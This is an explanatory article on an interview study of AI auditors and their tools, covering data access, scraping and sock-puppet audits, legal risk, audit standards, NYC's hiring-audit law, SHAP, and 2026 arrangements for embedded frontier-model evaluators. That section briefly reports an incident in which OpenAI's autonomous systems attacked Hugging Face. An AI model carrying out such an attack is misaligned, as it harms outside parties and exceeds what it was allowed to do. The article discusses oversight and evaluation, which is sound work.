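# Victor Ojewale's interview study of AI auditors and the tools they need

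## Who was interviewed, and how was the study done?

An AI audit is an independent evaluation of an AI system already in use. It is meant to inform a consequential decision, such as whether an employer may keep a hiring tool or whether a company must change its product. Some audits are required by law. New York City's Local Law 144 obliges employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit and publish the results. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has studied the auditors who do this work. Outsiders conduct other audits uninvited. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined a score that American courts used to estimate the risk of reoffending, and in 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured how well commercial face-analysis software classified people of different skin tones and genders.

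For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems or build tools for auditors. They also catalogued 390 tools, counting any resource an auditor might use, including checklists and guidebooks as well as software. The paper came out as a preprint in February 2024. The version published in 2025 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, has 435 tools and the same number of participants. A later workshop abstract, *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, also gives 35 practitioners, alongside "over 400 tools".

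### Auditors and accountability

Ojewale and colleagues define an internal auditor as someone who works inside the audited organisation but apart from the product and engineering teams that built the system. They still count such an auditor as independent because of that separation. External auditors work outside the organisation, as journalists, academics, lawyers, regulators or civil society researchers. Internal auditors get better access and more cooperation, but their work can end in "audit washing", where the audit gives false assurance about a system. External auditors are freer to choose their questions, but they usually work without the company's help.

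Others define internal and external auditors slightly differently. The Mozilla Foundation counts contractors of the audited organisation as internal auditors. In its account, internal auditors check compliance with procedures, principles and law, while external auditors want a material change, such as a recall or a new policy, for the people they represent. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, divides auditors into first-party (a company's own staff), second-party (its contractors) and third-party (people with no contract).

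The authors use "accountability" in a legal and political sense. A company is accountable when it has to face consequential judgement for how its system behaves and what it does to people. If an auditor measures a bias correctly and publishes the result but nothing happens, there has been an evaluation but no accountability. The authors therefore expect a tool to help the auditor bring about consequences as well as measure well.

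### Ojewale and the Mozilla project

Victor Ojewale, the first author, is a PhD student in computer science at Brown University. His profile at CNTR, a Brown research centre on responsible technology, lists his interests as algorithmic audits, human-computer interaction and the evaluation of large language models. Before starting his doctorate in 2023, he worked as a data scientist and, according to his web page, as a research assistant on Mozilla's Open Source Audit Tooling project. His co-authors are Ryan Steed of Carnegie Mellon University, Briana Vecchione of the research institute Data & Society, Abeba Birhane of Mozilla and Trinity College Dublin, and Inioluwa Deborah Raji of Mozilla and the University of California, Berkeley.

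Raji ran the Mozilla project, whose first phase was to be a survey and taxonomy of audit tools, which is nearly what half of this study is. When the Mozilla Foundation announced the project, it said that the technology industry largely lacks auditing mechanisms and that it was time to invest in tools. The project therefore assumed from the outset what the authors conclude, that auditors lack adequate tools. This is no reason to disbelieve the conclusion, but it is a reason to give more weight to what participants brought up without prompting and to complaints that building more tools would not fix.

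Most of the opinions in the paper are the participants'. Ojewale and his co-authors selected and arranged them and added their own recommendations, but a journalist's remark about a platform is the journalist's view and not necessarily Ojewale's.

### The interviews

The study had three research questions: what tools are available to support AI audits, which of them auditors use and how, and what auditors need. The catalogue of tools was meant to answer the first question, and the interviews were meant to answer the other two.

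Ojewale and colleagues held 27 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes each, with people at 24 organisations. They began with professional contacts who had done notable audit work and were active in auditing circles (convenience sampling), and followed up some referrals (snowball sampling). The interviews were semi-structured, so the interviewers asked nearly everyone a core set of questions and used the rest as follow-ups in whatever order the conversation allowed. Participants could remain anonymous and could skip questions, though none did. Ethics boards at three universities approved the protocol.

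Interviewers first asked participants how they had come to auditing, whether they considered themselves internal or external auditors, what system they had audited, and what their notable successes and failures were. They then asked which tools participants used, who had chosen them, where the tools caused trouble, and when it was better to build a new one. Finally, they asked what obstacles arose in designing, performing and communicating audits, whether there was a tool participants wished for, what existing tools failed to capture, and how much money, time and staff an audit required.

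None of the listed questions is about access to data or legal risk, yet the two subjects take up a good part of the results. An interviewer may have introduced them in an improvised follow-up, but since the protocol focuses so heavily on tools, the participants seem to have raised these concerns themselves.

The researchers transcribed the interviews and coded them inductively, drawing themes from the transcripts instead of applying a fixed list. They used descriptive codes, which label what a passage is about, and values codes, which label the attitude or belief behind it. A complaint about the price of a platform's data might get one code for its subject and another for the distrust it expresses. The researchers then grouped codes and quotations into findings in joint sessions. They report no measure of agreement between coders, a common omission in qualitative work of this kind. More inconveniently,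 they don't say how many participants made each point. They attribute findings to "several", "many" or "multiple" participants, and in one case say that participants "unanimously" saw a need for shared infrastructure. That claim is hard to assess, because none of the listed questions on the subject was put to everyone.

### Who took part

The preprint labels participants P1 to P35 and groups them by employer at the time of the interview. The table below follows the preprint's participant table as printed. The last column counts the participants the authors quote or cite by number in the text.

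| Employer | Interviews | People listed | People quoted or cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology company | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Technology start-up | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Government agency | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| University | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Research non-profit | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Civil society non-profit | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Non-profit news organisation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Law or consulting firm | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 27 | 36 | 18 |

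The list of participants has 36 entries for 35 people. P27 appears both at a large technology company and at a law or consulting firm, P28 appears both in a government group and at a law or consulting firm, and P26 is missing. One of the two P27s is presumably P26. If P28 belongs with the consultants, the government group has eight people instead of nine, and the total is 35. These are probably clerical errors, and no finding depends on them, but the exact number of officials who took part is uncertain.

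Because of that group interview, it is safer to think of the study as 27 conversations than as 35 separate testimonies. Government is the largest category by number of participants, but it supplied only two of the 27 interviews. In the larger of those two, eight or nine people shared an hour at most, or about seven minutes each. The authors quote only one of them, P21. The other official they quote, P25, was interviewed alone. The regional figures, 22 for North America and 5 for Europe, also add up to 27, so they count interviews rather than people.

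Fifteen of the 27 interviews were with people at universities, non-profits and news organisations, and eight were with people at technology companies, large or small. Employer is only a rough guide to whether someone is an internal or external auditor. The authors list P3 at a university but quote them as an internal auditor whose verdicts carry weight inside an organisation. They do not say how many of the 35 people interviewed were internal auditors and how many were external.

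### The survey of tools and its seven stages

The researchers began the catalogue in August 2022 with 148 tools from academic papers, government reports, news articles, earlier lists and the interviews; 79 of these were projects, papers and organisations they already knew from their own work. By October 2022 they had added 181 more through keyword searches on Google and GitHub (a site where programmers share code) and by following links from tools already on the list. They had added another 61 by September 2023. They sorted the 390 tools into 30 categories, and the categories into seven stages of an audit.

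| Stage | What the tools are for | Example | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Finding systems and harms to investigate | AI Incident Database | 43 |
| Standards | Setting the principles and criteria of an audit | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Controlled access to the data or model of the company that runs the system | Airbnb's Project Lighthouse | 12 |
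| Data collection | Gathering evidence on how a system treats its users | Selenium, which automates a web browser | 42 |
| Performance analysis | Measuring and explaining a model's behaviour | IBM's AI Fairness 360 | 116 |
| Audit communication | Presenting results to a wider audience | Google's Facets | 2 |
| Advocacy | Organising action in response to harms | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub | 13 |

These counts come from the running text of the preprint. They add up to 412, which is more than 390, presumably because Ojewale and colleagues placed some tools in more than one stage. Their summary table has slightly higher figures, including 194 for standards and 126 for performance analysis, and adds up to 437. A diagram of the stages in the first version of the preprint adds up to 438. Ojewale and colleagues group standards, transparency infrastructure, data collection and performance analysis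 under "evaluation", and the other three stages under "accountability". The proportions are nearly the same in all three sets of counts, with about six times as many tools under evaluation as under accountability.

The imbalance is unlikely to be the result of the researchers overlooking dozens of specialised tools for reporting results, at least in English. They looked hardest where they had found least, and continued each Google search until two pages in a row, of 30 results each, turned up no audit tool. But they used search terms such as "audit", "fairness" and "responsible AI", which would seldom find the general-purpose tools an auditor might use, such as a word processor for writing up findings or a mailing list for running a campaign.

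### How much weight the sample can carry

The authors quote or cite 18 people, about half the sample. P7, a journalist, supplies about ten quotations, many of them on platforms and data, and nobody else supplies more than about five. P1 is only paraphrased, and the authors do not quote anyone from the three interviews with research non-profits. Interview researchers normally choose the people who put a point best, and the other half of the sample may well have agreed with them. But a reader cannot check that, and the paper's most vivid passages often rely on one reporter who works from outside the companies.

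The researchers sorted the answers into the seven stages after the interviews, without having asked participants about the stages themselves. They used a taxonomy they had built from the tools, the interviews and their own experience as auditors. The order of the themes therefore did not come from the transcripts, though the themes themselves may have. This makes it risky to infer much from how often a stage comes up. The protocol included obstacles in communicating audits, but it had no direct question about advocacy or about how auditors find the harms they investigate. If participants said little on either of those subjects, the questions may be the reason. The catalogue and the interviews are also not fully independent evidence, because tools that participants mentioned were added to the catalogue.

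Ojewale and his co-authors describe themselves as outside the prominent AI developers but within the Western AI industry, with funding from a large American foundation. Three of them had some experience of studying or developing AI at American technology companies. Their catalogue consists mainly of English-language tools from Western organisations, and they warn that the analysis may not fit other parts of the world. They also tried translated queries on search engines such as Baidu, and regional keywords such as "African", but found nothing new. They concluded that their method had missed tools from other regions.

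Recruiting through professional networks also narrowed the sample, and the researchers say less about this effect. All five want stronger accountability, and the people they know who have done notable audit work probably want it too. They were less likely to contact a commercial auditor who thinks the present arrangements work well. Only three participants came from law or consulting firms, although such firms are an obvious choice for a company that has to buy an audit.

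The study interviewed 35 people, which is not small for the field. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, by Costanza-Chock and co-authors, surveyed 152 people but interviewed only ten, and the Ada Lovelace Institute spoke to 17 practitioners in 15 interviews about the New York law. *Who Audits the Auditors?* also catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations that did algorithmic audits or closely related work, which gives some idea of the field's size. Thirty-five people chosen through acquaintance cannot represent a population that large, and percentages calculated from them would not mean much.

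Interviews like these can give good evidence that a problem exists and of how it arises. One careful account can be enough, such as an auditor's description of how a scraper (a program that copies data from web pages) keeps breaking, or of how much time lawyers need to spend before one tool can be released. When people in different jobs, such as an official and a journalist, separately describe the same trouble with messy data, it is harder to attribute the trouble to one employer or one grievance. Finding out how common it is among auditors in general would require a survey.

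## What did auditors say about getting data?

Trouble getting data was one of the participants' most common complaints. The model operator (the organisation that runs the audited system) may give auditors access to its data or model. Otherwise, auditors have to collect evidence from outside by watching how the system treats its users. Ojewale and colleagues found twelve tools for getting access through the operator, nine of them built by companies, and 42 tools for collecting evidence from outside, only eight of them built by companies.

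P7, the journalist, and P24, an auditor at a civil society non-profit, together supply about two-thirds of the quotations on data. Both talk mainly about online platforms, so their complaints apply more to social media than to, say, a hospital's diagnostic software.

### Access on the operator's terms

Operators often grant access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. An auditor's program might request every public post that contains a certain phrase, and the platform would return those posts with their dates and authors. The platform decides what the service costs, how much anyone may download and which details the data includes.

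P24 said that rising prices were cutting auditors off from data. Reddit had started charging for its API, and Twitter's charges had become "astronomical". P24 blamed AI developers for the increases, because they were scraping both sites in bulk to train large models.

Auditors who can pay may still not get access. P6, also at a civil society non-profit, said that companies usually give access only to people "willing to say nice things" about the technology, and wished for a way to force companies to hand over data. This is one person's impression, and the study has no count of refused requests to check it against, but companies that can choose their auditors have an obvious reason to choose friendly ones.

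Platforms also tend to ask applicants what they intend to study, which can spoil the study. For example, if a platform knows that an auditor wants to test whether housing advertisements reach fewer Black users, it can refuse the request, temporarily change how it delivers those advertisements, or release only data that make it look good. P7 feared that official access would lead to "more of a cover up than there is now". But platforms have a legitimate reason to ask. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's app, and a platform that never asked about purpose would make a repeat more likely.

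Participants also said that operators often left out some or all of the details an auditor needs to interpret the data, such as where it came from, how the operator sampled it, which version of the model was running and why the designers made their choices. An auditor who finds a bias in March can't tell whether the system in use in June still has it without knowing which version was tested. And if the operator doesn't explain how it sampled a thousand posts, nobody can tell whether they represent the whole platform or only its most popular users.

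P7's preferred remedy was an "inspectability API", a standard interface that platforms would have to provide. Researchers could use it to download records and run tests, such as specifying two users who differ only in where they live and comparing what the platform recommends to each. P24 similarly wanted a setting for controlled experiments on data from the platforms themselves. But the platform would still run the interface, so someone would need outside evidence to check that its results matched what real users saw.

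P12, who worked at a start-up, imagined an independent archive of all the relevant data, open to anyone who wanted to build something with it. Auditors would no longer have to explain their purpose to the company they were auditing. But much of this data is personal, because a record of what a platform showed someone reveals a lot about them. A public archive would have to leave that data out or make it less precise. Companies would also have to supply the data. Both proposals therefore depend more on legislation than on software.

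### Collecting evidence from outside

External auditors in particular often gave up on the operator and gathered evidence themselves. They had three main methods for online systems.

To scrape a site, an auditor writes a program that loads each page, extracts the relevant parts of its code (the price, the author, the label on an advertisement) and saves them to a table. The program depends on details of the page that the site's owner can change at any time. If the owner renames a label or starts loading posts only as the reader scrolls, the scraper may stop working or, worse, keep running but collect the wrong data. P7 said that templates exist but that the team almost always had to build custom scrapers, which "break all the time" on unusual cases and take a lot of work to maintain. P7 doubted there was a solution.

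With data donation, users give the auditor a record of what the system showed them. Typically, a volunteer installs a browser extension that copies certain content as they browse, and the auditor removes identifying details and pools the records. The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, built its Citizen Browser from scratch for this purpose. Donation captures personalised results that no public page displays. But volunteers may differ from other users, so the auditor has to recruit a balanced panel or draw more cautious conclusions.

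A sock-puppet audit replaces the volunteers with fake users. The auditor creates several accounts that are alike except for one trait, such as stated gender. A browser-automation program like Selenium then runs the same searches and clicks from each account and records the results. If the "men" see more advertisements for well-paid jobs than the "women", and the difference persists over many repetitions, stated gender is the likely cause. This method gives the auditor experimental control that donated data lack, though the fake users may not behave much like real ones.

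P7 thought that outside methods were often better, despite the labour they involve. Inside access "can actually be a trap", P7 said, because auditors can see so little from inside. A journalist rarely sees the algorithm but can analyse its outputs, which are what affect people's lives. This argument is strong for audits of whether a system treats people unfairly, since an auditor can show that an advertising system discriminates without knowing which line of code is responsible.

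The case for collecting data from outside is weaker when the danger arises before a system is released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for inside access to the most capable AI models. Apollo, which evaluates such models, says tests of a finished model could not have caught a recent incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Scraping would not have found it either. Miranda Bogen writes more generally in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025) that each way of assessing AI involves a trade-off between access and credibility.

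### Understanding and cleaning the data

Data could still be hard to use once auditors had it. P25, an auditor at a government agency, said that "90% of the work" was finding out what the tables and columns meant and whether it made sense to join them, and then working out useful measures. A join links two tables through something they share. For example, an agency might keep applicants in one table and decisions in another, with an identity number in both. If some people applied twice, a careless join will duplicate their rows, and the duplicates may create an apparent bias.

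The 90% is a figure of speech, but people in quite different jobs said much the same. P3, who worked at a university, said most of the value of data infrastructure lay in cleaning data. P7 said data quality took a lot of human work and had long wanted a better way to do it. P15, another journalist, worried that data might not be what they appeared to be. P20, also at a university, wanted tools to tell synthetic data from real data, now that datasets had grown too large to inspect by hand.

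Ojewale and colleagues found no tool made for managing or processing audit data. Participants didn't name one either, and none appeared in the audit reports the researchers read. The gap may be smaller than it seems, since the searches would seldom have found general-purpose software such as databases, which can already join tables and remove duplicates. P25's problem was not knowing what the columns meant, which the people who made the database could explain more easily than any new program could.

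### Fear of legal action

Auditors who collect data from outside a platform often break its terms of service, and several feared the consequences. Ojewale and colleagues cite Ad Observer, a browser extension through which volunteers donated the advertisements they saw on Facebook. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of the researchers behind it, even though the volunteers had agreed to share this data. The company first implied that a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, required this. The FTC called the claim inaccurate, and Facebook backed down from it.

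P24 conceded that companies had not often acted on the legal risks, but expected them to do so once audits became "threatening enough". P7 called the amount of legal work needed to release even one tool "insane". Fear of these risks also affects who does audits, as P24 said that organisations frequently asked about their liability and that some hired a contractor to carry the risk for them.

The law that worried auditors most was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American anti-hacking statute. It forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the authorisation one has, and it has no clear exemption for public-interest research. Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors who violate terms of service may be criminally liable under the Act. They mention *Sandvig v. Barr*, in which the American Civil Liberties Union sued on behalf of researchers who wanted to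 test websites with fake accounts, but they don't report the outcome. In March 2020 a federal court in Washington concluded that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Act. It dismissed the suit as moot because the researchers' plans would not have violated the statute.

A year later, the Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States*, a case about a police officer who took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Court held that people exceed their authorisation when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. It did not decide whether a written policy is enough to put something off limits or whether that requires a technical barrier such as a password.

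In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges solely for breaching terms of service, such as by creating fictional accounts on hiring and housing sites. The same year a federal appeals court found that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate the Act.

All this happened before the preprint appeared in 2024, so its account overstates the criminal risk, at least for auditors who stay on public pages or open test accounts without bypassing a technical barrier. The civil risk is more serious. A court later found that hiQ, the company scraping LinkedIn's profiles, had breached the site's user agreement. P7 wanted an exemption from the CFAA, but that would not have prevented the ruling or stopped Facebook from closing the Ad Observer accounts.

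### Access under the EU Digital Services Act

P7 would have preferred such an exemption to the data access promised by the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. P7 said that whenever the law had required platforms to open an API, the platforms had "somehow always made it impossible to do real accountability".

The Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to let qualifying researchers use data that are already public, such as posts and view counts. Researchers can also apply to a national regulator for data that are not public. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that their work concerns systemic risks in the EU. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data, though the platform may ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets.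 The regulator makes the final decision instead of the company, which answers part of P6's complaint. But researchers must still explain their purpose in advance, and a reporter like P7 would not ordinarily qualify for the non-public data.

The first rule started poorly. In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made requesting public data so burdensome that researchers often got partial or unreliable results. That December it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access, partly through terms of service that forbade them to scrape public data. P7 had accurately predicted this sort of conduct. But a regulator had now punished a platform for it, which gives the European rule more force than a platform's voluntary offer. The detailed procedure for non-public data took effect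 only at the end of October 2025, so it was too early to tell by the end of that year whether it works.

### The embedded evaluators of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, two AI companies began admitting outside evaluators to their offices. These evaluators study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and look mainly for dangerous behaviour. Most of the interviews concerned other settings, but the terms of the evaluators' access are directly relevant to P6's complaint that companies let in only their friends.

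Anthropic announced in October that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories set beforehand, and it decides what belongs in them. Evaluators had less protection under an earlier arrangement, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one of Anthropic's reports for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have blocked publication of that review, though it made no redactions.

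METR has since shown that an invited evaluator can disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR accepted Anthropic's judgement that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. However, readers could not fully check METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that this evidence could help rival developers. METR was free to state its broadest conclusions and to disclose the fact that Anthropic had made redactions.

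OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It has six weeks and takes no payment. OpenAI must approve each staff member, decides on requests for further access and may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can report which requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce says this is not comparable to the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

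Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. It may publicly explain the limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes two further terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work.

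In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to its employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Anthropic had made the same point about standards in September, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced a partnership with a consulting firm that helps other businesses deploy AI.

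P6's complaint therefore doesn't fully apply to these companies. They have given access to at least one evaluator willing to contradict them, and the evaluators can say publicly when a restriction has affected their work. But the companies still chose whom to invite, and an auditor neither company wants has no more right to access than P6 had.

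## What did they say about standards, methods and existing tools?

Auditors asked for more standards, although standards were already the largest group in the catalogue, with 184 of its 390 tools. Ojewale and colleagues count 75 of these as principle statements and similar documents, mostly from non-profits and government agencies, and 41 as checklists and other self-assessments for developers and researchers. A principle statement might commit an organisation to fairness, and a checklist might remind a developer to check whether the training data represent everyone the system will affect. Neither specifies how many cases an auditor should test, which measure of error to use or what result counts as a failure.

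The catalogue has plenty of standards for how AI systems should behave, but participants mostly wanted standards for how to audit them.

### Too general and too narrow

P8, who worked at a large technology company, said that companies "really, really struggle" to work out what they should do when they audit their use of machine learning. P8 didn't think a checklist was the right answer, but said that many companies had no idea where to start and that a tool with a built-in framework could help them. P8 gave the example of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework covers safety, security and privacy as well as fairness, but Ojewale and colleagues found its advice on specific evaluation techniques fairly broad, so a company that adopts it will still have to choose its tests.

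Other participants thought the guidance covered too little. P6, at a civil society non-profit, wanted help with "the non-fairness components of an audit". P21, a government official, had to assemble open-source tools to cover criteria such as explainability, privacy and transparency, and said this took expertise. These complaints apply more to the written guidance than to the software. Of the 116 tools for performance analysis, 63 measure accuracy or safety, 33 help explain a model and only 27 measure fairness. But a good benchmark score doesn't show that a product does what its seller promises, and only two of the tools support qualitative analysis.

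P2, also from civil society, said that even an auditor with a legal benchmark in mind may not know which metrics to use. Suppose a law forbids discrimination in lending. An auditor could compare how often the lender approves applicants from each group, or how often it rejects people in each group who would have repaid. A lender can pass one test and fail the other, and a better tool can't settle which test the auditor should use. Reid Blackman, who runs the ethics consultancy Virtue, said in an interview for *Who Audits the Auditors?* that no system can be fair by every metric at once, so somebody has to decide which metric suits the case.

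P2 was also nervous that lawmakers were writing audits into policy without saying what the audits were for. But auditors disagree about how much a law should specify. In the 2022 survey behind *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 47% of respondents wanted regulation to define explicitly what an AI audit involves, and 53% wanted it to provide only standards and guidelines. Liz O'Sullivan, chief executive of the audit firm Parity, feared that a vague requirement would attract disingenuous businesses, while Cathy O'Neil, who runs another audit firm, feared that lawmakers would settle on too narrow a definition.

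### Lawyers, engineers and regulators

P12, at a start-up, described a "culture or communications gap" between legal and compliance staff and engineers. Engineers need a number to write a test, so they can't work with a word like "reasonable" the way lawyers can. Regulators could help the two groups understand each other, but P13, at a university, said that half the time there was nobody to contact and called the process "a black hole". P13 suggested relying on insurance and liability as well. An insurer that expects to pay for discrimination claims has a reason to ask for evidence before it sets a premium, even if regulators don't respond.

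P14, at a large technology company, wanted regulators to divide their guidance into "must, could, should". "Must" would be a legal minimum in non-technical language, "should" a precise and feasible way to comply, and "could" a set of best practices for companies able to do more.

For a rule against bias in hiring software, the "must" might forbid employers to use software that disadvantages applicants because of their sex or race. The "should" might recommend that employers compare how often the software advanced each group over the past year and investigate any rate below four-fifths of the highest. The "could" might suggest repeating the test after every update and extending it to age and disability. Lawyers could then write the "must" without choosing a metric, and a regulator could revise the "should" as methods improved. But companies might treat the "should" as all that anyone expects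 of them.

### When the law prescribes the metric

New York City's Local Law 144 comes close to giving auditors the precise instructions that P2 found missing. It prescribes a calculation called the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing each rate by the highest gives an impact ratio of 1 for men and 0.8 for women. If the software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

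A prescribed metric makes audits easier to combine and automate. Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits from 44 published reports into one dataset, although the reports came in so many formats that finding and extracting the results took hundreds of hours. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that the audit firm Eticas built to run the required tests in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They sell audits, but they too identified problems with the law's metrics and the reliability of the data.

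Gerchick and colleagues concluded that the audits were inadequate as evaluations of bias, partly because demographic data was missing. Suppose that, in the example above, 20 more women applied without stating their sex and the software rejected them all. The women's selection rate would fall to 40 out of 120, and their impact ratio from 0.8 to 0.67. An audit that left out these applicants would still report 0.8. When the researchers allowed for missing data, they found that many tools' impact ratios could fall below four-fifths.

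The metrics also did not reflect how employers use the software. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1 for both. But an employer that interviews only the ten highest scorers might interview nine men and one woman. Some auditors used test data instead of records of real applicants, so an employer could learn less from the audit about its own hiring.

The New York law requires impact ratios to be measured but sets no minimum, so an employer can keep using software that does badly. The four-fifths threshold comes from federal employment guidelines, and the agency that enforces them calls it a rule of thumb. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews about the law. Nine of the 17 participants described the threshold as a flawed target that they had to address to satisfy clients, though the law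 never mentions it.

The law covers only software that "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion, so two employers using the same product may disagree about whether they need an audit. Groves and colleagues found that industry lobbying had narrowed this definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

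For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 with a published audit and 13 with the required notice to applicants. Outsiders can't tell whether the other employers broke the law or decided that it didn't apply to them. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the impact ratios collected for *Null Compliance* were above 0.8, but this figure is hard to interpret because employers that expected poor results had an incentive to decide that they were exempt.

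New York is an imperfect test of prescribed metrics because the law's scope and enforcement were also weak. The state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). But better enforcement would not fix the missing data or the median. *Auditing Work* and the study by Ojewale and colleagues agree that auditors need clearer standards, but the two are not wholly independent because Briana Vecchione co-wrote both.

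### Doubts about the methods

Some participants distrusted the tests. P4, who worked at a start-up, was "still not convinced of the validity, even, of some of those methods" used in tools for monitoring and validating models. P4 also worried that testing with simulated data could become "an academic exercise".

P25, a government auditor, raised a more specific doubt about changing a model's inputs one at a time to see how the output changes, because the altered inputs may not describe anyone who could exist. For example, an auditor testing a benefits system might change a claimant's age from 50 to 19 but leave the 25 years of employment unchanged. The auditor would learn something about the model but very little about how it treats 19-year-olds.

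P5, at a large technology company, worried about reproducibility. Developers want to keep improving a model, so the version in a published evaluation may differ from the one other people analyse. P5 wondered whether this was deceptive. It does make disagreements hard to settle, because an outsider who gets a different result can't tell whether the company made a mistake or changed the model. Keeping the tested version available would solve this, at some cost to the company.

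P24 attributed some of the variation in quality to where auditors work, and said that academics demand stronger evidence and more novelty than civil society groups do. Several participants wanted auditors to publish their data and tools so that others could inspect them. Ojewale and colleagues found that 30% of performance-analysis tools were proprietary, compared with 22% of the whole catalogue. Among the performance-analysis tools for explaining models, the figure was 42%. The catalogue includes only tools that someone has listed publicly, so it probably understates how much auditors rely on private ones. Auditors are not very open about their own methods either. *Who Audits the Auditors?* reports that only seven of 43 auditors supplied any documentation when asked for a link to their audit process. Several cited confidentiality agreements with clients.

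### SHAP as an example

A method can be open-source and still be unsuitable for an audit. SHAP, a free and very popular open-source tool, scores how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. It uses the Shapley value, a game theory formula for dividing a team's winnings according to what each player adds.

Suppose a model scores job applicants on experience and postcode, and the average score is 50. For one applicant, knowing only their experience raises the prediction to 60, knowing only their postcode raises it to 54, and knowing both raises it to 70. Experience adds 10 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 13. Postcode adds 4 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its value is 7. The two values add up to 20, the difference between this applicant's score and the average score.

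With more inputs, the calculation averages over every possible order. For an input *i* among *n* inputs, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S ranges over every set of inputs that leaves out *i*, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known. SHAP commonly estimates v(S) by filling in the unknown inputs with values from other people and averaging the predictions. This can produce the kind of impossible person P25 complained about, such as a teenager with decades of experience.

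Ojewale and colleagues object mainly to how people use the scores. They cite a 2020 paper in which Elizabeth Kumar and co-authors argue that Shapley values are easy to misuse and may be unsuitable for judging whether a procedure was fair, telling people how to get a better decision, or deciding what a model ought to do. In the example, the 7 points for postcode describe a difference from the average, so the applicant can't use them to predict their score after moving house. If race were not an input, the scores also wouldn't directly reveal racial bias, even if the model used postcode as a substitute for race. Ojewale and colleagues add that official guidance often recommends such tools, which may give users false confidence.

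None of the participants Ojewale and colleagues quote mentions SHAP. P4 didn't name the methods that seemed doubtful, and P25 was talking about altered inputs in general. They chose SHAP because it was the most popular performance-analysis tool on GitHub, where about 20,000 users had starred it. But anyone who builds models can star a project, so stars are poor evidence of how many auditors use it. The criticism of SHAP comes from the technical literature, and the interviews provide no evidence for or against it.

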